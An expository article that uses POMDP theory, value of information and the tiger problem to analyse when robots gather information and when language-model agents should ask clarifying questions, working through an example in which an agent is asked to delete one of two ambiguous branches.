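# Information-gathering by POMDP robots and clarifying questions by language-model agents

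## Acting when the state or the request is uncertain

An agent that lacks a fact it needs can act on its best guess or first try to find out, which can use up time, energy or someone's patience. Researchers in operations research and robotics have studied this choice for decades using a mathematical model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Language models that operate software for people now face the same choice when they decide whether to ask the user what an instruction meant.

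A robot stands in front of two closed doors. Behind one is the room it has to reach, and behind the other is something that will wreck it. Its microphone picks up faint noises that usually seem to come from the dangerous side. The robot can listen again or open a door. A coding agent, a language model with access to a programmer's files, faces a similar choice when it receives the message "delete the old branch". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and two fit the description: `checkout-legacy`, which sounds old but changed last week, and `checkout-v1`, which nobody has touched for fourteen months. The coding agent can read the project's history, ask the user which branch they meant, or delete one. Neither agent can directly observe the one fact that would settle its choice, and in both cases a wrong guess would do far more harm than taking another moment to check.

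### The parts of a POMDP

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set out the model for researchers in artificial intelligence. The model has six parts, listed below for the robot at the doors.

- States: the ways the world might be. There are two, danger on the left and danger on the right.
- Actions: open the left door, open the right door, or listen.
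- Transitions: T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Listening leaves the danger where it is.
- Rewards: R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s. The safe door earns something, the other door costs a great deal, and listening carries a small charge.
- Observations: what the sensors can return, here a noise on the left or a noise on the right.
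- The observation model: O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time, a figure borrowed from the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues' own two-door example.

The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A POMDP without the observations and the observation model is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state.

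Since the robot does not know the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. The most likely state alone is not enough to choose an action. A robot that is 51% sure the danger is on the left has the same best guess as one that is 99% sure, but only the second should open the right-hand door. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief contains all the information about the current state in the record of past actions and observations, so the robot does not need to keep that record.

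After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

To update its belief, the robot carries the old belief forward through the state transitions, multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) still use the same formula in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*.

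If the robot starts at 50/50 and hears a noise on the left, danger on the left gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and danger on the right gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. A second noise on the left raises the probability of danger on the left to about 0.97, while a second noise on the right returns it to 0.5.

Ordinary movement changes beliefs too. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the others all look alike. An agent that is equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares tries to move east, with a 10% chance of going west by mistake. If it then does not see the goal, its belief shifts from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. Because ordinary actions can also be informative, a POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering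 actions such as listening, reading a map or asking for directions. A planner weighs what each action would reveal together with its expected reward and its effect on the world. This calculation resembles the value of information, the expected gain in a later decision from learning something first, but extends further into the future.

All of this assumes what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, also assumes that the agent knows all these quantities before it starts. This is not unreasonable for a microphone in a hallway, because an engineer can measure how it performs, but it is a much larger assumption when the observations come from a person.

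### What a language-model agent has instead

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step, an ordinary program gives the model a text containing the goal, the record so far and the latest observation, which might be the contents of a file or an error message. The model returns some reasoning and an action, such as a tool command or a message to the user. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and repeats the process. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, writes this in one line of notation: the reasoning, the action and any reported uncertainty are together a sample from the model's output, given the goal, the history, the observation and the prompt.

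A language-model agent's loop plainly has actions and observations, but it normally has no explicit belief or reward. The model's internal activations may well encode something like a belief, but no part of the loop computes separate probabilities for `checkout-legacy` and `checkout-v1`, or assigns a number to how bad it would be to delete the wrong one.

Matsnev finds that most ways of extracting such a probability are impractical for someone building on a commercial model, because providers rarely expose the model's internal probabilities and drawing many samples at every step is slow and expensive. The remaining option is to prompt the model to state its confidence, even though models tend to be overconfident. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, faced the same difficulty when they wanted to track what fourteen models took a user to want. After every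 turn, they had each model rank fifteen candidate tasks in a separate conversation thread, so that the list could not leak into the exchange with the user. The experimenters added this ranking for measurement, and an agent in ordinary use does not produce one.

### The user's intention as the hidden state

An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to choose the right action. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes this precise by starting with a complete written specification of what the user wants and hiding some details from the assistant, which can then ask for them one at a time. By that standard, "delete the old branch" is missing one detail, but real requests can leave out much more. In one shopping task from Dai and colleagues, the complete specification names a toy construction excavator for children aged three and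 over, and the vaguest opening message is "I need something to keep him busy".

Such a request can be treated as a POMDP in which the user's intention is the hidden state. Asking a clarifying question corresponds to listening at the door, the reply is the observation, and the observation model gives the probability of each reply given what the user means and what the agent asked. *IntentRL* (2026), which concerns an agent that questions the user before a long research job, uses the simplest form of this set-up, in which the user's intention is complete and stays fixed throughout the dialogue. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) write out the update, in which the new belief in an intention is proportional to the old belief times the probability that a user with that intention would have sent the message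 the agent received. The original request counts as the first piece of evidence.

Suppose the name makes `checkout-legacy` the more likely of the two branches, with probability 0.6. The agent asks whether the user means that one, and the user says yes. Suppose also that a user who means it says yes 95% of the time, and a user who means the other branch says yes 5% of the time, out of haste. Multiplying each branch's prior probability by its probability of a yes gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the belief in `checkout-legacy` rises to 0.57 / 0.59, or about 0.97. If the user had instead replied "the one nobody needs", which is about as likely under either intention, the belief would have stayed at about 0.6 and the question would not have helped.

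Researchers differ on whether the user's intention stays fixed during a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), it can change between turns as the user adds a constraint, revises one or switches to another task, and these changes act as state transitions. Dai and colleagues take an intermediate position, in which the true task is fixed but the part of it that the user has put into words develops during the conversation. If intentions can change, a user's reply from ten turns ago is weaker evidence than it was when given, and the agent's belief should become less certain over time.

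Some evidence suggests that identifying a task is a separate obstacle from carrying it out. The fourteen models that Dai and colleagues tested scored between 81% and 88% on the fully specified shopping benchmark. When a simulated user opened with the vaguest kind of request, the models ranked the right product first only 22% of the time on average by the time they ended the conversation and committed to a choice. The averages were 28% for professional tasks and 32% for terminal-based coding tasks. People in the same setting reached 48%, so the exercise is hard for them too. The specified and vague scores measure different things, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which probably lowered their scores. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, though it seems fairly safe to say that one exists.

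### Three kinds of ignorance

Before it deletes anything, the coding agent might be uncertain about three things. The first is whether `checkout-v1` contains work that never reached the main version of the program, which it can look up with one command. The second is which branch the user had in mind, which only the user knows. The third is whether its own model of the situation is right. Perhaps this user calls anything written before the last redesign "old", or perhaps deletion on this system is harder to reverse than the agent assumes.

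Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that an agent should retrieve information when it lacks knowledge and ask the user when the request is unclear. An agent cannot choose between the two from a single confidence score. In Matsnev's example, a shopping agent may report low confidence because the shop stocks many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size. Matsnev therefore had models report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request as two separate numbers, and ask a question when the uncertainty was high. On a simulated household benchmark with half the tasks deliberately underspecified, this raised the F1 score for asking by 73% over a single-score baseline, averaged across five models. (F1 combines the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked with the share of the tasks on which it asked that were underspecified.)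 Separating the two numbers evidently helps, but both are self-reported, and F1 does not measure how much a question burdens the user or how much harm a mistake would do.

An agent can also sometimes learn what a user intends by looking it up instead of asking. If the user wrote to a colleague yesterday that `checkout-v1` could be removed, that message is good evidence of the user's intention.

Researchers have traditionally divided uncertainty into epistemic, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric, which it would not. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division breaks down for agents that converse. The uncertainty in an ambiguous request is irreducible if the agent must answer at once but reducible if it may ask first, so the label depends on which actions are available. Specialists also disagree on the definitions. For example, a learner may have narrowed the possibilities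 to two models, one predicting "yes" with certainty and the other "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. A POMDP planner doesn't need these labels, because it only has to work out what each available action would reveal.

Uncertainty about the agent's own model is the most awkward kind, because the agent's belief doesn't reflect it. If the microphone in the door example is right 65% of the time but the robot's model uses 85%, then after two noises on the left the robot's belief that the danger is on the left is 0.97, when it should be 0.78. The robot opens the right-hand door at a calculated risk of 3%, but the real risk is 22%. It applied Bayes' rule correctly, but with the wrong accuracy for the microphone. Kaelbling and colleagues came close to this problem when they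 remarked that a POMDP agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answered that a correct model makes the beliefs match the true probabilities, which doesn't help when the model is wrong.

Doshi and Roy's *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement* deals with robots that talk with people, where phrases are ambiguous, speech recognition is noisy, and a POMDP has many parameters. *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement* (Doshi, Pineau and Roy, 2008) treats such parameters as additional hidden state, so the agent holds a belief over candidate models as well as over the state of the world. Because ordinary actions may reveal little about which model is right, the agent can also query an expert. When the expected loss from its least risky action exceeds the fixed penalty for a query, it names the action it thinks best and asks the expert whether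 to take it. If an expert is available, such a query can catch an error that a search or a question about the user's wishes was not meant to find.

### How far the correspondence holds

The match between a hidden state and a hidden intention is exact once someone has fixed the set of possible intentions, a prior over them, and a rule for how a user with each intention behaves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start from an assistance game, a model in which agent and user share a goal that only the user knows at first, and turn it into a POMDP by fixing the user's behaviour. The benchmark by Dai and colleagues is a POMDP by construction, though its user is a language model whose reply probabilities nobody could write out as a table. With real users the match is only an analogy because, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can list every intention a person might express in language,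 and trustworthy priors and likelihoods may not exist. A language model's own probabilities could stand in for them, but these often shift with typos and text length, so their method uses a handful of intentions that a language model proposes and then scores for consistency with the conversation. A deeper mismatch is that some users have not yet made up their minds. Listening does not change which door is dangerous, but a user who has never thought about which branch to remove may form the intention only on reading the question.

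## What an answer is worth

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer improves the decision that follows. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this idea for business problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) gave it the form that researchers on POMDPs and language models still cite.

Suppose the coding agent told to "delete the old branch" finds two candidates, A and B, and believes with probability 0.7 that the user means A. Deleting the right branch earns 1, deleting the wrong one loses L, and doing nothing earns 0. L depends on the project. It might be 0.2 if anyone can restore a deleted branch in a minute, 9 if the branch holds a week of someone's work, and 30 if it is the only copy of something customers rely on.

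### The decision before and after the answer

If the agent has to decide now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(a, s)

where b(s) is its belief that the user means branch s, and U(a, s) is the payoff of action a in that case. The value of a question q is the average of this quantity over the possible answers, minus what the agent could already expect:

VoI(q) = Σₒ Pr(o | q, b) V(bₒ) − V(b)

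Here bₒ is the belief after answer o, computed with Bayes' rule. If asking the question reduces the payoff by c, the agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

With L = 0.2, deleting A without asking has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.64. If the user always answers correctly, the agent gets 1 every time, so a perfect answer is worth 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. With L = 9, deleting A has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the agent does better to leave both branches alone and get 0. A perfect answer is then worth 1, because it raises the payoff from 0 to 1.

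Real users misread questions and mix up names. Suppose the user's answer is right 90% of the time, whichever branch they mean. The agent will hear "A" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and its belief in A will then rise to 0.63 / 0.66, or about 95%. It will hear "B" with probability 0.34, and its belief in B will then rise to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%.

With L = 0.2, the agent follows whichever answer it hears. Its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88, compared with 0.64 without asking, so the answer is worth 0.24. With L = 9, the agent deletes A if it hears "A" but deletes nothing if it hears "B", because being 79% sure of B is not enough to justify the risk. Its expected payoff is 0.63 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.36, compared with 0 without asking, so the answer is worth 0.36.

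The answer is useful for different reasons in the two cases. When mistakes do little harm, the agent would have deleted A without asking, so all of the gain comes from hearing "B" and changing its plan. When mistakes do serious harm, the agent would otherwise have done nothing, and the gain comes from hearing "A", which makes it safe enough to act.

The value of the answer first rises with the stakes and then falls. It climbs from 0.2 at L = 0 to a peak of about 0.67 at L = 2.33, where the agent is indifferent between deleting A and doing nothing. From L = 21 upwards it is zero, because a single answer that is right 90% of the time no longer makes any deletion worth the risk. The value falls only because the agent can choose to do nothing, which is harmless. If the agent had to delete one of the branches, the value would keep growing with L and reach 6.2 at L = 30.

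Authors define "value of information" in slightly different ways. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use it for the expected payoff after the answer, and compare that with acting now in a separate step. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, defines it for whole policies, as the difference in expected reward between an agent that plans to update its belief on whatever it observes and an agent that plans as if it never will. A question is worth nothing to the second kind of agent, because in its plans an answer never changes what it does.

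### Why a free answer cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

An agent that hears an answer can always ignore it. With L = 0.2, an agent that plans to delete A whatever the user replies still expects 0.64. Of this, 0.624 comes from the cases where it hears "A" and 0.016 from the cases where it hears "B". If it instead deletes B when it hears "B", the contribution from those cases rises from 0.016 to 0.256. The increase of 0.24 is the value of the answer.

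The general proof has the same structure. An ideal reasoner's belief after the answer must on average equal its belief before, because otherwise it could predict which way it was about to change its mind. In the example, 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 gives the original 0.7. The expected payoff of any fixed action is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so on average the answer does not change that either. But the agent can choose the best action for each answer, which on average cannot do worse than choosing one action for all of them. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both prove this with Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

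The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state a stronger version, that postponing a decision is strictly better if the agent can first see free evidence that might change it. If no possible answer would change what the agent does, the information has exactly zero value.

### When an answer can do harm

The proof covers answers that cost nothing and change nothing except the agent's belief. Few questions to a busy person meet that description.

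Subtracting the cost from the value is a simplification. Raiffa and Schlaifer discuss the value of information in the part of their book that assumes the utility of sampling and the utility of the final decision add. In some problems, the cost of observing depends on what the agent is trying to find out. Krause and Guestrin give the example of a diagnostic test whose risk to the patient depends on which illness the patient has. Their method can handle this by letting the cost vary with the state, so that it is included in the average instead of being a fixed amount.

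Asking a question can also change the situation it asks about. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume in their proof that the agent has the same actions, with the same payoffs, before and after the question. If the branch must be deleted before tonight's release and the user is on a plane, waiting for an answer removes the option of acting in time. Other people may also react to the question. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* examines how acquiring information publicly can affect the decision-maker's prior judgements, and through them the value of the information. If the agent asks about branch B in the team's chat channel, a colleague may hurry to add unfinished work to it, changing the branch the agent was asking about.

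The result also fails when the agent's model is wrong, as with the robot that overrated its microphone. Suppose L = 9 and the user is right only 60% of the time, but the agent still assumes 90%. It asks, and deletes A whenever it hears "A". Even though the information is free, the agent's true expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.6 − 9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.66, compared with 0 if it had never asked. This policy breaks even when the user is right about 79% of the time.

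A further problem, specific to language-model agents, is that they may fail to come up with the best action even when their beliefs are good. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the expected shortfall in payoff for an agent that generates K candidate actions after hearing the answer and picks the best of them. If payoffs span a range D, and each candidate independently has at least a 1 − δ chance of being within ε of the best possible payoff, the expected shortfall is at most ε + (D − ε)δᴷ.

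With L = 9, payoffs run from −9 to 1, so D = 10. If the agent finds the best action 90% of the time (ε = 0, δ = 0.1), it could lose as much as 1 on average with a single candidate, which is more than the 0.36 that the answer is worth. With two candidates, the bound falls to 0.1 and the answer is certain to help, provided that the agent can tell which candidate is better. These figures assume the worst case, in which a bad candidate loses the full 10, and a real agent's bad candidates would usually lose less.

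### Information gain measures something else

Another way to score an observation, which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, is by how much uncertainty it removes. Researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s), which is 1 bit for an even choice between two possibilities and 0 for certainty. The expected information gain of a question is H(b) minus the average entropy after the answer.

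The coding agent starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Hearing "A" leaves it with 0.27 bits and hearing "B" leaves it with 0.73, for an average of about 0.43, so the expected information gain is about 0.46 bits. This calculation does not use L, the loss from a wrong deletion, so the gain is the same whether L is 0.2, 9 or 30. The value of the answer does change with L, and is 0.24, 0.36 and 0 respectively.

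The two measures can also rank questions differently. For example, the agent's list of possible intentions might distinguish eight equally likely reasons for the clean-up, none of which bears on which branch the user means. Asking "why do you want it gone?" would then yield an expected 3 bits, compared with 0.88 for a perfect answer to "which branch?" An agent that maximizes information gain would ask about the reason first and be no closer to knowing what to delete. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize the measure for this reason.

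Information gain is a special case of the value of information. If the payoff for each possible intention is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it, then the expected payoff is −H(b), and the value of information becomes the expected information gain. So information gain is what an answer is worth to an agent that only has to report well-judged probabilities, not act on them. Some tasks are close to this. In Krause and Guestrin's running example, wireless sensors monitor the temperature around a building, and the goal is to be as certain as possible about the temperatures for a given amount of battery power. They use an entropy measure there, and list the decision-theoretic value of information as a separate objective for cases where someone has to choose an action.

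Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, describe a subtler problem with rewarding information gain when a robot's movements make it less certain of its position. Moving quickly adds m bits of uncertainty, and moving slowly adds a smaller amount, h. A sensor reading then removes k bits in either case. The robot is less certain of its position after the quick motion, but information gain counts only the bits the reading removed. Lauri and colleagues write that information gain favours the quick motion, but by their own definition it should equal k for both motions and favour neither. It would favour the quick motion if the sensor were good enough to leave the robot equally certain of its position either way, because the reading would then remove more uncertainty after the quick motion. They avoid the problem by penalizing the uncertainty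 that remains instead of rewarding the amount removed.

One reason to use information gain is that it needs no payoffs, and for many requests nobody has written any down. Another is a result in Wei's analysis of active inference, a theory of behaviour in which agents receive credit for gaining information as well as for reaching preferred outcomes. Wei proves a bound on how far such an agent falls short of the best policy, and finds that the credit for information partly makes up for planning as if later observations would never change the agent's mind. The same credit can lead the agent to keep gathering information when it should be doing the task. An agent that adds bits to payoffs also needs a weight to relate the two, which Lauri and colleagues leave to the user.

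### What a confidence threshold leaves out

Many systems use a simpler rule, in which the agent asks questions until its confidence passes a fixed threshold and then acts. Deleting a branch that the user means with probability p is better than doing nothing when p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L). For L = 9 the break-even point is 90%, so a designer who sets the threshold at 90% implicitly assumes that a wrong deletion is nine times as bad as a right one is good. For L = 30 the break-even point is about 97%. For L = 0.2 it is 17%, and since one of two branches always has a probability of at least 50%, deleting the likelier one is always better than doing nothing.

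Where that assumption is false, the agent can ask too much or too little. With L = 0.2, it starts at 70% confidence and asks, even if the interruption subtracts 0.5 and the answer is worth only 0.24. With L = 30, a single answer of "A" raises its confidence to 95%, so it stops asking and deletes the branch. The expected result is 0.955 − 0.045 × 30, a loss of about 0.41, whereas leaving both branches alone would have lost nothing.

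An agent cannot decide when to stop asking from the break-even point alone, even if that point is correct. With L = 9, an agent that has heard "A" once is 95% confident and can expect 0.55 from deleting. If it asks for a second, independent answer and deletes only if that one is also "A", it can expect 0.82. The second answer is worth 0.27, which may be well above the cost of asking, but an agent with a 90% threshold would delete without considering it. The threshold only compares acting with doing nothing, while the choice between acting and asking again depends on what questions are available and what they cost.

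Thresholds can still be right. Lauri and colleagues cite Krishnamurthy and Djonin, who found conditions under which the best sensing policy has a threshold structure, but the position of such a threshold has to come from the payoffs and costs. Designers can also fit a threshold to data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare their own method with several others, including one that asks questions until the belief has lost a certain fraction of its maximum entropy, and they tune that fraction on a validation set. A fitted threshold presumably reflects the typical stakes in the data, which is fine if the next request has similar stakes.

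### When one answer is worth nothing and two are worth a lot

All the calculations for a single question assumed that the agent would act or give up right after the answer. This assumption, called one-step lookahead, can lead to serious errors.

With L = 30, the agent needs to be about 97% sure before it deletes anything. One answer can raise its confidence to 95% at best, so it will do nothing whatever it hears, and the answer is worth 0. Now suppose it gets two answers whose errors are independent. Both will be "A" with probability 0.57, and its belief in A is then 99.5%. Both will be "B" with probability 0.25, and its belief in B is then 97.2%, just above the break-even point. If the answers disagree, its belief in A returns to 70% and it does nothing. The three cases contribute 0.477, 0.033 and 0, so the pair of answers is worth 0.51.

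An agent with one-step lookahead never reaches the second question. It values the first question at 0, so it doesn't ask it if there is any penalty for asking. If it had already heard "A", it would value the second question at 0.72 and ask it for any smaller penalty. Each calculation is correct on the assumption that the next answer will be the last, but that assumption stops the agent from asking the first question.

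The table gives the value of the answers for each size of loss.

| Loss L from a wrong deletion | Best expected payoff without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value of one 90% answer | Value of two independent 90% answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |

When the penalty for a mistake is small, the second answer adds only 0.04 to the value of the first. At L = 9 it adds as much as the first did, and at L = 30 all of the value comes from the second answer. A function of a set is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a set never helps more than adding the same item to one of its subsets. The bottom row of the table violates this condition, because the second answer adds 0.51 after the first but would add nothing on its own.

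Krause and Guestrin prove by example that value of information is not submodular. A hidden label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two noisy observations each match it three times out of four. A correct guess at the label earns 1, a wrong guess loses 3, and not guessing earns 0. After one observation the agent is 75% sure, so guessing has an expected reward of 0 and the observation is worth 0. With two observations, the agent can guess only when they agree, which makes the pair worth (3/4)² − 3 × (1/4)² = 6/16. They explain that an agent may need several observations to be convinced to change its action.

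The result matters because it means value of information lacks a guarantee that holds for submodular objectives that never decrease as items are added. For those objectives, a greedy method that repeatedly picks the best next observation reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible value for a given number of observations. Krause and Guestrin point out that many objectives used in practice do have diminishing returns. Information gain has them in the branch example, where the first answer yields 0.46 bits and the second a further 0.19, whatever L is. An agent that scored questions by bits would therefore have asked the first question at L = 30, which was the right choice because a second answer was available. It would also have asked the question if no second answer had been available, when the first would have been no use. An agent that greedily maximizes value of information may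 get none of the 0.51.

Krause and Guestrin also tested their scheduling method on a building's lighting control system, with three sensors that could each take up to ten readings during the day. One reading per sensor brought the total utility close to that of continuous sensing, so further readings could add little. A slightly wrong light level does little harm, so this case is much closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. Increasing returns are a danger mainly where a mistake is so harmful that no single piece of evidence can justify acting.

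The figure of 0.51 also depends heavily on the errors being independent. A user who confused the two branches once may well do so again when the agent repeats the question. If a user who errs once repeats the error half the time, the two answers together are worth about 0.15, and if the error recurs more than about two-thirds of the time, they are worth nothing. The agent would do better to get a second opinion elsewhere, such as from the project's history or a colleague, where the same confusion is less likely.

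### The cost of looking further ahead

The obvious remedy is for the agent to plan more than one question at a time, either by choosing a fixed set in advance or by deciding after each answer whether to ask another. Krause and Guestrin treat these as separate problems, subset selection and conditional planning, and the two give different results even in the branch example. Take L = 30 and a cost of 0.2 per question. An agent that commits to two questions expects a net gain of 0.51 − 0.4 = 0.11. An agent that asks a second question only if the first answer is "A" expects about 0.145, because after "B" a second answer is worth only about 0.10, less than the cost of asking. At a cost of 0.27 per question, committing to two questions loses on average, but the conditional plan is still worthwhile.

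Looking two steps ahead can also fail. At L = 200, two answers are worth nothing, but three are worth about 0.53. Any fixed depth fails if the loss is large enough, so in principle the agent has to consider every sequence of questions within its budget.

That quickly requires a lot of computation. Krause and Guestrin found efficient exact methods for problems where the unknowns form a chain, such as the hourly temperatures at one sensor. In such a chain, once the agent knows the temperature at noon, the morning's readings add no information about the afternoon, so the algorithm can split the day at each reading and solve the parts separately. When the agent chooses all its readings in advance, the computation grows with the cube of the number of time steps, multiplied by the budget.

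The problem is much harder outside chains. One such model has a single hidden fact and many clues that are independent of each other once the fact is known, as in the branch example but with more sources of evidence. Krause and Guestrin show that even computing the value of a set of clues in this model is #P-complete, which means it belongs to a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. A direct calculation has to consider every combination of answers, and twenty yes-or-no clues have more than a million. Choosing the best set is harder still in the somewhat broader class of models that they examine. An agent can estimate the value of a set to within a small absolute error by simulating a modest number of possible answers, but it must still decide which sequences of questions to simulate.

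These results help explain why designers keep using one-step lookahead despite its known failure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe the one-step estimate in their own system for language models as tractable but myopic. Lauri and colleagues study when looking one step ahead can give reliable information about the best long-term action. For some POMDPs in which the states and observations have a natural order, such as near to far, they adjust the rewards in two ways that leave the best policy unchanged. Solving each adjusted problem one step ahead gives a lower and an upper limit on the best action. If the limits coincide, the agent has found the best action without looking further. Otherwise, it has fewer actions left to search. In their tests on tracking a moving target, the limits were informative and took little computation. It is hard to see how to apply them to a user's intentions,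 which usually have no natural order.

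## How robots planning over beliefs came to look before acting

A robot makes many moves in a row, and what it sees on one of them may not matter until much later. Planners for POMDPs handle this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a belief in terms of the beliefs that could follow it:

V(b, d) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′, d − 1) ]

Here d is the number of steps left, r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, b′ is the belief after action a and observation o, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With no steps left, the value is zero.

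The equation includes no reward for learning itself, so all of the value of sensing comes from later task rewards. Listening at a door has a negative immediate reward, so a robot should listen only if the beliefs that might result are worth enough more than its present one to offset that penalty.

### The tiger problem

The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues is the earlier two-door example with a tiger as the danger and specific rewards. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening, which is again right 85% of the time, gives −1. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the episode ends when the robot opens a door and later rewards count in full.

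Opening a door at the start is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After one sound the robot is 85% sure, and opening the safer-looking door is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. After two sounds from the same side it is 97% sure, and opening is worth about +6.7. Sounds from opposite sides cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. In the table, the value of listening is the value of listening once more and then acting optimally.

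| Lead of one side over the other | Belief in the likelier side | Value of opening now | Value of listening again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The robot should keep listening until it has heard three more sounds from one side than the other. With a lead of two, opening a door already has a positive expected reward, but listening again has a higher one because there is still a 3% risk of losing 100.

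The best stopping point also depends on what else the robot could do with the time. In the original version, the problem restarts after each opening, so time spent listening delays the next chance to earn 10. Stopping at a lead of two then earns about 1.08 per step on average, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three, so the robot does better to accept the larger risk.

### Why the value function is convex

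Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one step remaining, opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p, opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, and listening is worth −1. Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p, and the value of the belief is the highest of the three lines at p. This value falls from 10 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 0.1, stays flat until p = 0.9, and climbs back to 10 at p = 1. The resulting curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it.

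The same argument works for any number of steps. A complete plan, which specifies what to do after every possible observation, has one expected reward if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. Its expected reward at belief p is the average of the two, weighted by p, so its graph is a straight line too. The value function is the upper edge of the lines for all possible plans, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. Laouar and colleagues credit the result to a 1973 paper by Smallwood and Sondik.

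Because the curve is convex, the earlier result that a free answer cannot hurt an ideal reasoner holds for any number of remaining decisions. An observation helps more when the curve bends more between the possible new beliefs. One sound moves the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.15 or 0.85. With one step left to act, all three beliefs lie on the flat stretch at −1, so the sound is worth nothing. After two sounds, the belief is 0.03, 0.97 or back at 0.5, and the average height is 0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (−1), or about 4.7. That is a gain of 5.7 over the starting height, more than the 2 points that listening twice subtracts. A robot that plans only two steps ahead therefore expects −2 from the tiger problem and has no reason to open a door. With three steps, it expects about +2.7.

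### The robot that drives away from its goal

*Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, 2010) applied planning over beliefs to robots that move continuously through space. In its light-dark task, a robot has to reach a goal on a flat surface without knowing exactly where it is starting from. Its position readings are accurate in the light and poor in the dark. The goal is in the dark and the light is in the opposite direction, so the robot does best to drive into the light, find out its own position and then drive to the goal.

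The detour is worthwhile because readings are much more accurate near the light. Suppose that the goal is at 0 on a line, the robot is somewhere around 2, and the light is brightest at 5. The robot's estimate of its position has a variance of 5, a typical error of about 2.2. The noise in a reading has a variance of 0.1 plus half the squared distance from the light. When the robot combines its estimate with a reading, it adds the reciprocals of their variances to get the reciprocal of the new variance. One reading at the goal would reduce the typical error only to about 1.9, while one at the brightest point would reduce it to about 0.3. The robot would need 126 readings at the goal to learn as much, and the detour adds only 6 units of travel. In practice, it would need a few readings to find the brightest point because it starts out unsure of its position.

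To find such a route, the robot must predict how readings it has not taken yet will change its belief. Platt and colleagues simplify this by planning as if the robot will always receive the most likely reading. If the belief is a Gaussian, a bell curve described by a mean and a variance, the most likely reading leaves the mean where the plan put it and shrinks the variance by a predictable amount. Each series of movements then leads to a single series of means and variances, and the planner can treat the variance as one more coordinate to reduce. The robot can change that coordinate only indirectly, by going where the readings are good. When real readings make the belief differ from the planned one, the robot plans again.

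This shortcut assumes that every reading will arrive as expected, so the plan never includes a change of course. In the tiger problem, an observation is valuable because it can make the agent change course. The planner therefore needs another reason to reduce its uncertainty, such as a penalty on the variance that remains when the robot reaches the goal.

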